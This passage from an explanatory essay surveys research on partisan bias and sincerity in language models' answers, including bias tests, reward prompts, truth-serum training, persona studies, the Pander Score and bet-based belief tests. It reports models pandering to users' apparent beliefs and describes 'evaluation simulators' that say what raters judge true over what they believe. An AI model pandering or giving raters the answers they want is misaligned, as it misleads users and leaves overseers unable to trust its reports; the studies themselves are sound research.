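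A model can also decline to answer when it lacks the relevant information. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

That result isn't specific to politics, but guessing matters for contested facts too. Like a survey respondent who can't say "don't know", a model that guesses has to base its answer on something, which could be the claim one side writes most often. Admitting ignorance makes the model less likely to repeat that claim.

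### What developers' bias tests score

Developers publish their own tests of political bias, but the published scores say little about factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily slanted. Another model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
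- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of bias. Both figures concern the five faults, and an answer could avoid all five and still give the wrong unemployment rate, so neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT makes partisan errors.

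Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite sides. A grader checked whether a model helped equally with both requests, acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusing. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude but does not score it in this test.

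This measure could penalize accuracy on a contested fact, because the grader looks for similar "strength of evidence" in both replies. If one user asks for evidence that unemployment rose under Obama and another asks for evidence that it fell, an accurate model can give the second user far more evidence. This may not affect the scores much, since most of the test concerns policy positions, where equal treatment is a more reasonable goal.

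Anthropic's September 2026 system card still covers political even-handedness and factual hallucinations in separate sections. A model could get only 3% of political facts wrong, with every error favoring the same party, and still do well on tests of general accuracy and balance, because neither test measures which party the errors favor.

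## Offering models rewards for accuracy

An experimenter can't pay a language model the way they pay Dale. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring rules for people assume that people want the payment. That assumption is hard to justify for a model, and a simulated payment is hard to make credible.

Researchers have tried three substitutes: promising a reward in the prompt, announcing the formula they will use to score the answer, and training the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A promise or an announced formula is text the model reads, so it matters only if it changes what the model writes next. A training reward changes the model itself, even if no prompt mentions the reward.

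### Tips and threats

Many users believe that models work harder for a tip or under a threat, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that they tend to do better when threatened. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini Flash. The models answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Each question came alone or with one of eight additions, such as a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, a threat to punch the model or kick a puppy, or an email saying that a model that made mistakes would be shut down. Every model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

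On average, the tips and threats made no meaningful difference. Only 5 of the 40 comparisons on the science questions and 10 of the 40 on the engineering questions were statistically significant. The largest gain, nearly 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash in engineering, came from a prompt about an expert who needs a billion dollars for a mother's cancer treatment. That prompt also cast the model as an expert, so the money may not have caused the gain. The shutdown email lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because they sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question.

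Individual questions varied much more, with accuracy rising by up to 36 percentage points or falling by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit. Some of these swings are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 answers will differ by 36 points or more 1–2% of the time, and the study covered nearly 8,000 combinations of model, prompt and science question.

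These results don't show how a tip would affect answers about contested facts, because neither party has a preferred answer to a chemistry question. If Bullock and colleagues had asked people only about the price of gold and Bangladesh's independence, they would have concluded that payment has no effect.

Average accuracy could also hide an effect. If offering a tip removed a model's Democratic lean, the model would get more Republican-friendly facts right but miss some Democratic-friendly ones that it had got right only because of that lean. Its average score might stay the same while the partisan gap disappeared.

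### The test nobody seems to have run

A direct test would be to promise a model a reward for correct answers about contested facts and measure whether its errors become less partisan. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though two studies come close.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinion, without assigning any persona. Some versions encouraged accuracy, for example by warning readers that they would have to justify their opinions, and others encouraged party loyalty. The models did not reproduce the human pattern, and the highest correlation between a model's average answers and people's was 0.53. But the questions had no correct answers, because they were about opinions on policies such as fracking and tax cuts. In one of the original experiments, the accuracy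 instructions did not change people's opinions, so a model whose answers also stayed the same would have matched the human result.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few usable answers for any of the four comparisons. A test on contested facts would have to count unusable answers separately, because a prompt that makes a model decline to answer more often can shrink the partisan gap without making its answers more accurate.

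In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), models played Democratic and Republican characters who discussed misinformation. After the first round, the researchers reminded them about accuracy but offered no reward for it. Giving the characters the outlook of a global citizen worked better than the reminder.

### Announcing the scoring rule

Yamin and colleagues asked models how likely it was that patients had a condition such as heart disease or diabetes. In some prompts, they added that they would score each probability by its squared distance from the true outcome (the Brier score).

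The table compares how much each model's answers varied when researchers repeated the ordinary prompt with how far they moved when the prompt announced the score. Both columns use a probability scale from 0 to 1 and average over four medical tasks:

| Model | Variation between repeats | Difference with the score announced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
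| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Even if the announcement had no effect, two independent answers should differ by about 1.4 times the usual variation, or 0.14 for Llama. Llama's answers therefore seem to have really changed, while the others' did not. (The other three differences are smaller than this reasoning predicts, so the two columns may not be fully comparable.)

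GPT-5's answers stayed steady, which could mean that it was already reporting its credence or that it ignored the announcement. Llama's answers changed, but this doesn't show which of its two answers it would act on.

A better test would use a formula that rewards exaggeration, such as a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome. If a model moved its answers towards 0 and 1 only under that formula, it would be responding to the scoring rule and not just to a request for care. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt announcing this penalty, but their comparison covers only the squared penalty.

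On political questions, telling a model that its answer will be scored might also change who it assumes is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models already tend to assume the asker is an academic, and an offer to score their accuracy could strengthen that assumption. The answer might then shift towards what an academic would like to hear, whether or not it is true. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which studies models as stand-ins for survey respondents, cites evidence that models give more socially approved answers when they appear to be judged.

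### Paying for truth and paying to be believed

Developers who reward answers in training have to decide how to judge the answers. If they check them against official statistics, they reward true answers. If they use human raters who can't check the facts, they reward answers that the raters find believable, which can depend on the raters' politics.

Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, tested how people respond to the second kind of reward. He recruited 750 American social-media users and made half senders and half receivers. Senders learned the correct answer to a factual question, such as whether unemployment got worse under Trump, and chose whether to send a true or a false message about it. Receivers then rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders had a better chance of winning a bonus if the rating was higher, while the others had nothing to gain from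 the rating.

Senders with nothing to gain sent false messages about 21% of the time. Paying senders to seem truthful raised that rate by 7.3 percentage points, or about a third. Most of the increase came when the false answer favored the receiver's party. Receivers knew how their sender was paid but rated paid and unpaid senders as equally truthful.

Thaler explains this with a simple model. A sender gets some satisfaction from telling the truth, but lies if the expected gain in rating is worth more. Paid senders expected a large gain, predicting that receivers who had started out undecided would rate a message 30 points higher if it suited their party.

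Unpaid senders were also about 5 points more likely to send a false message when it favored their own party. Thaler thinks this difference may be expressive. Among paid senders it was only 1 point, but they were 9 points more likely to send a false message when it favored the receiver's party. The drop from 5 points to 1 could be due to chance. If it is real, payment replaced expressive answering with something like sycophancy.

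The same thing can happen even if the model has no plan to please raters, because training strengthens whatever kinds of answer they preferred. If most raters belonged to one party, the model could learn that party's version of the facts. If they came from both parties and revealed their politics in conversation, it could learn to give each user the version that fits that user's politics.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

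Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried a reward that needs neither raters nor an answer key. They adapted the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004 to encourage honest answers to survey questions when nobody can check the answers. The method gives the highest scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

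Training works as follows:

1. The model receives a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion about it.
2. It responds 64 times, each time giving an answer and predicting how common the answer "true" will be.
3. Each response earns an *information score*, which is the logarithm of the actual share of its answer divided by the predicted share.
4. It also earns a *prediction score*, which is highest when its prediction matches the actual share.
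5. Training makes responses with high totals more likely and those with low totals less likely.

Suppose a user says that unemployment rose under Obama. In 48 of the 64 responses the model says it fell, and in 16 it agrees with the user. For simplicity, suppose every response predicted a split of 60% to 40%:

| | "Fell" | "Rose" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 75% | 25% |
| Predicted share | 60% | 40% |
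| Information score | +0.22 | −0.47 |
| Prediction score | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.17 | −0.52 |

Training would then make "fell" more likely. The method assumes that respondents treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately thinks unemployment fell should expect "fell" to be more common than the group predicts, so that answer has the best expected score.

This works only if the predictions are reasonably accurate. If the group had predicted that 90% would say "fell", then "rose" would be the surprisingly common answer and training would strengthen it. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to increase before it decreased, and it did increase early in four of the five training runs that used these scores.

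The test used 100 questions about subjects such as science, health and common myths. Before training, the small model SmolLM3 3B changed 23% of its answers when the prompt included a user's opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Directly rewarding correct answers worked about equally well.

The method worked less well on other models. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B were no less sycophantic on these questions after training, though they held their positions somewhat longer under repeated pressure in a separate test. Even for SmolLM3, the theory may not explain the improvement. Training on the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy by almost as much, although that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why. They prove that in a large enough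 group a sycophantic answer receives a lower reward on average than an honest one, but not that training will therefore make a model less sycophantic.

Using this reward on contested facts would raise two further problems. First, it favors the answer the model already tends to give, even if that answer is wrong. If all 64 responses repeat the same partisan error and predict it with complete confidence, each scores zero and training changes nothing. Second, the prompt asked what percentage of *people* would answer "true", as a stand-in for the percentage among the model's other 63 responses. On contested facts, these two percentages can differ widely. A model may correctly predict that many Americans would say unemployment rose under Obama, while almost none of its own responses say so.

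### Why a training reward can't guarantee sincerity

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether any training reward could guarantee honest answers, even to questions that people can't check. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it names what the model considers most likely. An honest answer in their sense is much like a sincere one.

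Suppose raters check a model's answers to 1,000 questions about jobs and crime against official figures, and never make a mistake. A model that reports its best estimate can earn full marks, and so can an *evaluation simulator*, a model that gives whatever answer the raters would judge to be true. No one could tell the two models apart from their training answers. They differ only when someone later asks about a matter on which the raters have no figures and would fall back on their politics.

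Friedl and colleagues prove two versions of this. If raters make mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model becomes an evaluation simulator, because predicting the raters earns more than being right. If raters make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The proofs depend on these assumptions:

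- Developers can reward only what they observe, which includes the model's answers but not its beliefs.
- The model gives the highest-scoring answers however circumstances change.
- Training has no preference for honest models over others that score equally well.
- The model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so a question means the same thing to both.
- For the first result, the model's answers affect nothing except its reward.

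No existing model fully meets the second assumption. The third is the easiest to doubt, because training could favor honest answers if they are simpler to learn than predicting raters' judgments. Developers could also base rewards on evidence from inside the model, which the theorem doesn't cover. So the second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but a model could still be honest.

Rewarding accuracy is easier when a contested fact has a published answer. Developers can then reward correct answers directly, and a model does best by giving its best guess. But this can't replace the payment experiment, because training may teach the model the answer, whereas paying Dale reveals something he already thought. If the model's answer is "fell" after training, we still don't know what it would have relied on before.

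### Interpreting a change in the answer

Offering a reward in a prompt doesn't change the model, so it is closer to paying Dale. If the offer has no effect on a contested question, the model may already be giving its best estimate. It may also have no better answer, treat the offer as irrelevant, or follow a partisan cue elsewhere in the prompt that outweighs it. People in Graham's study spent longer on the questions when offered a bonus, which showed that they had noticed it. A null result in a model needs similar evidence, such as longer reasoning when the prompt offers a reward.

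If the reward does change the answer, that is evidence against a stable mistaken belief, since the model could already give a better answer. But it doesn't show that the original answer was insincere. Suppose the forum thread from the earlier example now offers $2 for the correct answer, which makes a careful writer more likely. If the weight on the labor economist rises from 0.2 to 0.6, with the rest split equally between Obama's critics and supporters, the probability of "yes, unemployment rose" falls from 0.45 to 0.25, although the model has learned nothing about unemployment and has no use for the money. The model may also have learned from reports of the payment experiments that paid respondents give less partisan answers.

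Two comparison prompts would help. In one, researchers would promise the model the same tip whatever its answer, much as Bullock and colleagues paid some participants a flat fee. In the other, they would ask the model to answer as a careful statistician and offer no reward. If the statistician prompt changes answers as much as the promised payment for accuracy does, there is no reason to think the payment worked as an incentive. The careful answer may still be the model's sincere one, but only if the model also relies on it in tasks where it isn't told to be careful.

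## Changing the speaker's politics and the user's politics

Asking a model to answer as a careful statistician gives it a persona. Researchers have more often told models to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, to see whether they can produce each side's answers. Other experiments keep the model's role the same and change what the user seems to believe, to see whether the answer depends on who is asking.

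### Models that play Democrats and Republicans

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) had two older models, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 33B, play partisans and answer eight factual questions on subjects such as unemployment, taxes and immigration. An earlier experiment had put the same questions to 1,120 people. Some characters were described only as "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican", while others had a life story, such as that of a retired teacher from Portland who enjoyed birdwatching.

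The table gives the average partisan gap as a percentage of the true value. A positive number means the characters differed in the same direction as real Democrats and Republicans.

| Who answered | Number only | Reasoning, then number |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | – |
| GPT-3.5, characters with life stories | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, "typical" partisans | −25 | −22 |
| Vicuna, characters with life stories | 4 | 6 |
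| Vicuna, "typical" partisans | 0 | 4 |

The life stories produced a gap in the right direction, but it was less than a fifth the size of the human gap. Giving GPT-3.5 only a party label produced a large gap in the wrong direction. Chuang and colleagues also trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on Democrats' answers to four of the questions and another on Republicans' answers. The gap on those questions went from −27 to +29. The copies may simply have memorized the answers, but the result shows how easily training can reverse a gap when prompting produces one in the wrong direction.

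A partisan character can also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to politics. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that models given a physically disabled persona scored on average 33% lower on reasoning tasks than models given an able-bodied one. Persona experiments on contested facts also need some undisputed questions, because if a Republican character gets worse at arithmetic too, its errors about unemployment can't all be partisan.

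### Whether the characters reason like partisans

People engage in *motivated reasoning* when they reason towards a conclusion they want to reach. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saloni Dash and three coauthors, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, as evidence that assigning a model traits such as party and gender can bias it in this way. Pate and colleagues' own models had no personas and did not reproduce the human pattern, so the researchers suggest that any motives a model seems to have may depend heavily on its persona.

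Two of the four human studies they repeated tried to change people's wish to be accurate. In one, about a 2007 energy law, people who expected to justify their choice of party moved towards that party's position, but expecting to justify their opinion of the law made no difference. In the other, people were given politicized claims about fracking or carbon nanotubes, and warnings, corrections and appeals for accuracy raised support for the technology. Neither study paid people for accuracy. The remaining two studies varied things such as how far apart the parties seemed.

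Pate and colleagues also repeated the fracking and nanotube study with personas, giving models a party, ideology, age and other traits in the same proportions as the original participants. The answers changed, but their correlation with the human results stayed below 0.24 and was never statistically significant. This is weak evidence that models differ from people, because the study had only 12 conditions and, without personas, the models had supported the technologies in nearly all of them. It also doesn't contradict Dash and colleagues' findings, because a model playing a partisan could reach partisan conclusions and still not respond to an appeal for accuracy as a person would.

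It is hard to know how such an appeal affects a model that is playing a part. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* reminded the characters to be accurate and also told them to avoid letting their political affiliation influence their judgment. A model could follow this by playing a Republican who is trying hard to be right, or by no longer playing a Republican. Only the first would resemble paying Dale, because the second would be more like replacing him with another respondent.

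### Partisans as their opponents imagine them

A model told to be a Republican might answer as Republicans do, or as Democrats think Republicans do. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by testing what partisans believe about each other. In one of the surveys they used, people estimate how the other party's supporters rate each party. The question has a factual answer, since researchers can ask those supporters directly. People tend to overestimate how extreme the other side's ratings are.

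Kang and colleagues ran most of the test on base models. Some characters had only a list of traits, including their party. Others had a long life story in the form of an interview. A base model wrote the interview answers, and another model rejected any that contradicted earlier ones.

Real Republicans exaggerated by an average of 1.18 points. When given a list of traits, Llama 3.1 70B simulated Republicans who erred in the opposite direction (−0.77), while Qwen2.5 72B simulated Republicans who exaggerated almost four times as much as real ones (4.50). Life stories brought both models close to the human figure, at 1.01 and 1.06 respectively. They helped Qwen2 72B less, reducing its exaggeration from 4.45 to 2.72.

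Characters can also be too similar to each other. GPT-4o, prompted with expert summaries of each character, roughly matched the average human gap on a question about whether the other party would undermine democracy. But its characters' answers varied so little that the gap between Democratic characters' view of Republicans and Republican characters' view of their own party was almost twice as large as in people, relative to the spread of answers.

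The answers a model gives in character are therefore a poor standard for judging its default answers. If the default resembles what the model says when playing a Democrat, it may resemble only the model's stereotype of a Democrat. Comparing the default with real survey answers avoids this problem.

### What a persona effect can show

Frank, the imaginary Republican who really believes that unemployment rose under Obama, could probably guess that a Democrat would say it fell. His guess would show that he knows what Democrats say, but not that he agrees with them. Similarly, a persona experiment can show that a model can produce a side's answers, but not whether it gives them by default. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt could make Llama speak in character while its internal representation of the claims hardly changed. Evidence about the default has to come from models that haven't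 been asked to play a part, whether they are answering questions or analyzing data.

The result is more informative if a model gives the same unemployment figure when playing a Democrat, when playing a Republican and with no persona. Any error in the figure then probably doesn't come from a partisan voice learned from text, provided the model plays partisans convincingly on other questions. Many chat models may not do this. Kang and colleagues preferred base models partly because they think post-training pushes models towards a single voice, "often liberal, professional, and cautious in tone".

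### Speaking as a politician or to one

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 418 policy statements. In some prompts they assigned the model the identity of a party leader, such as "You are Alice Weidel" for the co-leader of the AfD. In others they assigned that identity to the user, as in "I am Alice Weidel". They did the same with leaders of other German parties.

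Batzner and colleagues call a shift towards the named politician's positions *persona-based steerability*. They prefer this term to "sycophancy" because it doesn't assume the model is trying to flatter anyone, and they conclude that their experiments found steerability. GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ were more steerable than Claude 3 Sonnet.

Steerability is easier to measure than flattery, but it doesn't explain why a model's answers shift. On policy questions, the user may even want the shift. A model that reads "I am Alice Weidel" followed by a questionnaire could reasonably assume that it should fill in her answers. Testing "I am" and "You are" prompts on contested facts would reveal more, because the unemployment rate is the same whoever asks. A change under "You are" would show that the model can play the part, while a change under "I am" would suggest that it defers to the user or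 has started answering as her.

### How the Pander Score works

Some users reveal what they believe without naming a party. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's answer moves towards the belief that the user seems to hold. Their method has six steps:

1. The researchers chose 349 propositions, about 50 in each of seven areas. The areas include politically polarizing topics, history, nutrition and moral claims.
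2. Two language models wrote about 32 messages for each proposition, 11,172 in all. Some sound as if they come from believers, some from skeptics and some from people with no clear view.
3. Each tested model replied to every message separately. It saw only the message and not the proposition behind it.
4. Two judge models estimated how strongly the user seemed to believe the proposition and how strongly the reply supported it. They did this by asking what someone with that attitude would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition were true. The researchers averaged the two estimates, or dropped the item if they differed by more than 0.2.
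5. The researchers removed any message in which either judge found substantial new evidence. They also kept only messages for which two further judges were at least 90% certain that a good reply had to be truthful about the proposition.
6. For each proposition, they fitted a straight line relating the reply's support to the user's belief.

The line has the form

logit(*c*) = *α* + *β* × logit(*v*),

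where *v* is the user's apparent credence and *c* is the credence that the reply expresses. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability *x* is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). On this scale, a move from 0.95 to 0.99 counts about eight times as much as one from 0.50 to 0.55. The intercept *α* is the model's starting point on that proposition, and the slope *β* is how far it moves with the user. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100, so a model that scores 20 moves about a fifth as far as the user does.

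Suppose a model gives a 0.2 chance that unemployment rose under Obama when the user has no apparent view. This is what it would express to a skeptic, whose own credence is 0.1, and to a believer, whose credence is 0.9:

| Pander Score | Reply to the skeptic | Reply to the believer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 70 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

A model with a score of 70 would tell the believer that unemployment probably rose and tell the skeptic that it almost certainly didn't.

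### How much current models pander

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models and published the results in August 2026. They scored conversational messages, in which the user mainly wants an answer, separately from instructional ones, in which the user assigns a task. For the eight flagship models, the scores on all propositions and on the political ones were:

| Model | Conversation, all | Conversation, political | Instructions, all | Instructions, political |
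|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | +1 | +2 | +19 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | +5 | +4 | +17 | +33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +7 | +9 | +18 | +30 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | +7 | +4 | +24 | +30 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | +14 | +16 | +34 | +40 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | +16 | +14 | +65 | +69 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | +18 | +18 | +45 | +59 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | +28 | +24 | +70 | +64 |

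In conversation, models pandered about as much on politics as on other subjects. Their pandering scores were highest on moral claims, from +17 to +39. Those claims have no checkable answer, so the overall scores slightly overstate how much the models defer on factual claims.

Every model pandered more when given a task. Going along with a user's assumption can be harmless, as when someone preparing for a debate wants talking points in favor of school uniforms. The filter in the fifth step is meant to remove such requests and keep ones like a doctor's request for a report that supports discharging a patient because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". A model can complete a task like this and still correct the user. When one user asked for a health sign containing an exaggerated number, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 used a more accurate one.

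Muse Spark scored almost twice as high on political instructions as it did overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored much higher on them than overall. Only 36 political propositions had enough usable instructions, so small differences between models mean little.

The rankings are more reliable than the scores. The judges agreed fairly well with human raters, with correlations of 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for messages. But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of +1 therefore doesn't prove that it never panders, since other messages could have produced a different score. Fable 5 also returned nothing for 978 messages, about 9%, which the score excludes.

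A high score also does not prove that a model is deferring to the user, since the model may only be continuing in the user's voice. Comparing replies to "I think unemployment rose under Obama" and "My brother thinks unemployment rose under Obama" could test this. The judges treat the second user as neutral, so if both messages shift the reply equally, deference to the user is not the main cause.

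### Why a score of zero can hide a partisan lean

The regression deliberately separates a model's starting point from how much its answers change between users. A model that tells every user there is a 0.8 chance that unemployment rose under Obama has a slope of zero on that proposition, and so does one that tells every user 0.02. A model could overrate every claim that favors Republicans by the same amount for every user and still get a perfect score. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well, and they warn against using their data as a test of truth. A low score is evidence against deference, but it doesn't distinguish a calibrated belief from a mistaken one or from a trained habit of avoiding some answers.

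A straight line can also miss some differences between users. If a model tends to agree with Democrats and contradict Republicans, it will express more support for a claim that favors Democrats both when a Democrat endorses it and when a Republican doubts it. The two effects can cancel and leave a slope of zero, even though the model answers both users differently from a neutral one.

To detect a fixed lean, researchers have to compare how much support models express for a claim, not how far that support shifts. Botas and colleagues did this once, to check that their judges could detect a difference they expected to find. They chose 50 propositions politically sensitive in China and predicted whether Chinese or Western models would support each more. They then compared DeepSeek Reasoner and Kimi K2.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

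The difference ran in the predicted direction on 38 of the 50 propositions and averaged about 6 percentage points. It can't show which models were more accurate, or whether the cause was their training text or later training that discouraged certain answers. It also has little to do with pandering, since one Chinese flagship model, GLM-5.2, pandered the most in conversation and the other, Kimi K3, was among the models that pandered the least.

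The same comparison could test for a partisan lean if researchers used American political claims with known answers. They would check whether a model's errors favor one party when the user doesn't reveal their politics.

### Facts for different kinds of users

In other studies, researchers tell the model something about the user that has no bearing on the answer. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, added short self-descriptions to questions from five factual tests. When the description didn't fit the subject, some models did much worse. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on medical research questions fell from 40% to 18%. On ordinary trivia, accuracy hardly changed for most of the newer models.

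Most of the lost accuracy did not come from telling users what they wanted to hear. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which the description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them the model claimed not to know something, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. For example, a model that could name the inventor of the hovercraft declined to do so for a professional swimmer. In 35 cases, the model took on the user's identity. One told an orthodontist that it couldn't answer a question about a European river because its knowledge focused on dentistry.

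Describing users with opposite attitudes could also lower accuracy by similar amounts. On a test of short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 32% of the time without a description of the user, 16% for users who doubted everything and 15% for users who believed everything. If the model had been adapting its answers to users' beliefs, the two descriptions would probably have affected it differently.

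Instructing the models to be objective made their accuracy change less when a description didn't fit the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same test changed by 22% without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the change shrank only from 89% to 58%.

None of these descriptions named a political party. An experiment that did would also need to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

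A model can also give everyone true facts but choose different ones for different people. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 political topics, on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. They measured how similar the replies were, not whether the facts were true. As a control, they asked each model the same question 100 times for the same person.

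In 20 of the 25 models, replies varied more between people than among replies to one person. When the researchers compared only the names of people, organizations and places in the replies, this held for 14 models, which is close to what chance would produce. The control used one topic and one person, so it gives only a rough idea of how much replies vary by chance on the other topics.

### When a model should adapt to the user

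Akpinar and colleagues think a model may adjust its wording and difficulty to the user, but not the facts. One pattern that Banyas and colleagues found fits this rule well. When asked whether the border with Mexico was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 a simpler explanation that compared border documents to a library card.

Qwen3 Max's replies to the same question are harder to judge. Some began with border enforcement and others with geography, and the users who got the enforcement version were older on average (39, compared with 21). Each version could be entirely accurate, but a model that regularly stressed enforcement to Republicans and geography to Democrats could still give the two groups different impressions. A model has much less room to do this when the question asks for a single official figure.

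Sometimes a user's belief is evidence. If a woman says that she compiled the government's unemployment figures and is sure the rate fell, a model has good reason to become more confident that it did. Botas and colleagues limited this problem by choosing subjects on which users were unlikely to know something the model didn't. By contrast, the fact that a user is a Republican is almost no evidence of what happened to unemployment.

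But it may reveal something about what he means. If he thinks the official rate leaves out too many people who have given up looking for work, a helpful model could give him both that rate and a broader measure. A Democrat who asked about the same two measures should get the same numbers.

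## Bets, decisions and data analysis as tests of belief

A model may give every user the same figure but not use it when making decisions. Graham and Yair had a similar doubt about Republicans who predicted Trump's return, so they asked these Republicans to choose between tickets for a prize drawing. With a language model, researchers can ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then check whether the two are consistent.

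If a model's stated probability is its belief, the probability should predict the model's choices, and the choices should contain no relevant information that the probability lacks. Dale says that unemployment rose under Obama but would bet that it fell, so his answer doesn't predict his bet, and the bet gives information about his belief that the answer doesn't.

### Two conditions on a stated probability

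Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to each of 100 claims and 60 of them turn out true, so it looks perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, it has to act on each claim or ignore it. It acts on 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and ignores the other 50, of which 15 are true. The choices separate likely claims from unlikely ones, which the stated probabilities don't do, so something other than a 60% credence must have guided them.

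Yamin and colleagues turn this idea into two conditions:

- *Sufficiency.* Once we know the stated probability, learning the model's choice doesn't help us predict the truth.
- *Monotone choice.* As the stated probability of an illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that suit patients who have it.

Neither condition requires assumptions about what the model values. A cautious doctor and a bold one could both meet the conditions while using different cut-offs, even if their choices were partly random. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meeting both conditions behaves just like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities. This doesn't prove that the model believes them, since a skillful enough deceiver could also meet both conditions.

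A model that inflates all its probabilities by the same rule would also pass the test, because they would still rank the claims in the same order and carry the same information. A partisan lean is easier to detect if the test mixes claims that favor different parties. A stated 60% might reflect a belief of 50% on a claim that favors Democrats and 70% on one that favors Republicans, and the model's choices would show the difference.

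Yamin and colleagues applied both conditions to the four models and four medical tasks from their test of an announced score, with 200 cases per task. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, children with fever and children who wouldn't stop crying. In one conversation the model gave a probability that the patient had a medical condition. In another it diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred.

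All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the choice together. In the invented example with 100 claims, adding the choice would cut the mean squared error by 37.5%. In the medical tasks, adding the choice cut the error by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. By task, the average reduction was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. For diabetes, nearly all of the improvement came from Llama.

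The models did better on monotone choice. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met the condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and only Llama on the fever task violated it.

A model can fail the sufficiency test without having a hidden belief. If a thermometer is slightly unreliable, a second reading improves on the first, even though both measure the same temperature. A model that says 75% once and 90% the next time is also unreliable, so its choice can add information merely because it is a second reading. Researchers need more than two readings of each case to separate noise from concealment.

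### How a bet puts a number on a belief

Bets also solve the problem of uniform exaggeration, because the odds fix the scale. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if a claim is true and loses 1 point if it is false. Someone with a credence of *q* expects to gain

*q* × *r* − (1 − *q*) = *q*(*r* + 1) − 1,

which is positive when *q* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The table shows this for the four bets that Smolin and Wilder used:

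| Points won (*r*) | Credence needed to accept | Expected gain at a credence of 0.30 | Expected gain at a credence of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.10 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 20% | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | +2.00 | +0.50 |
| 19 | 5% | +5.00 | +2.00 |

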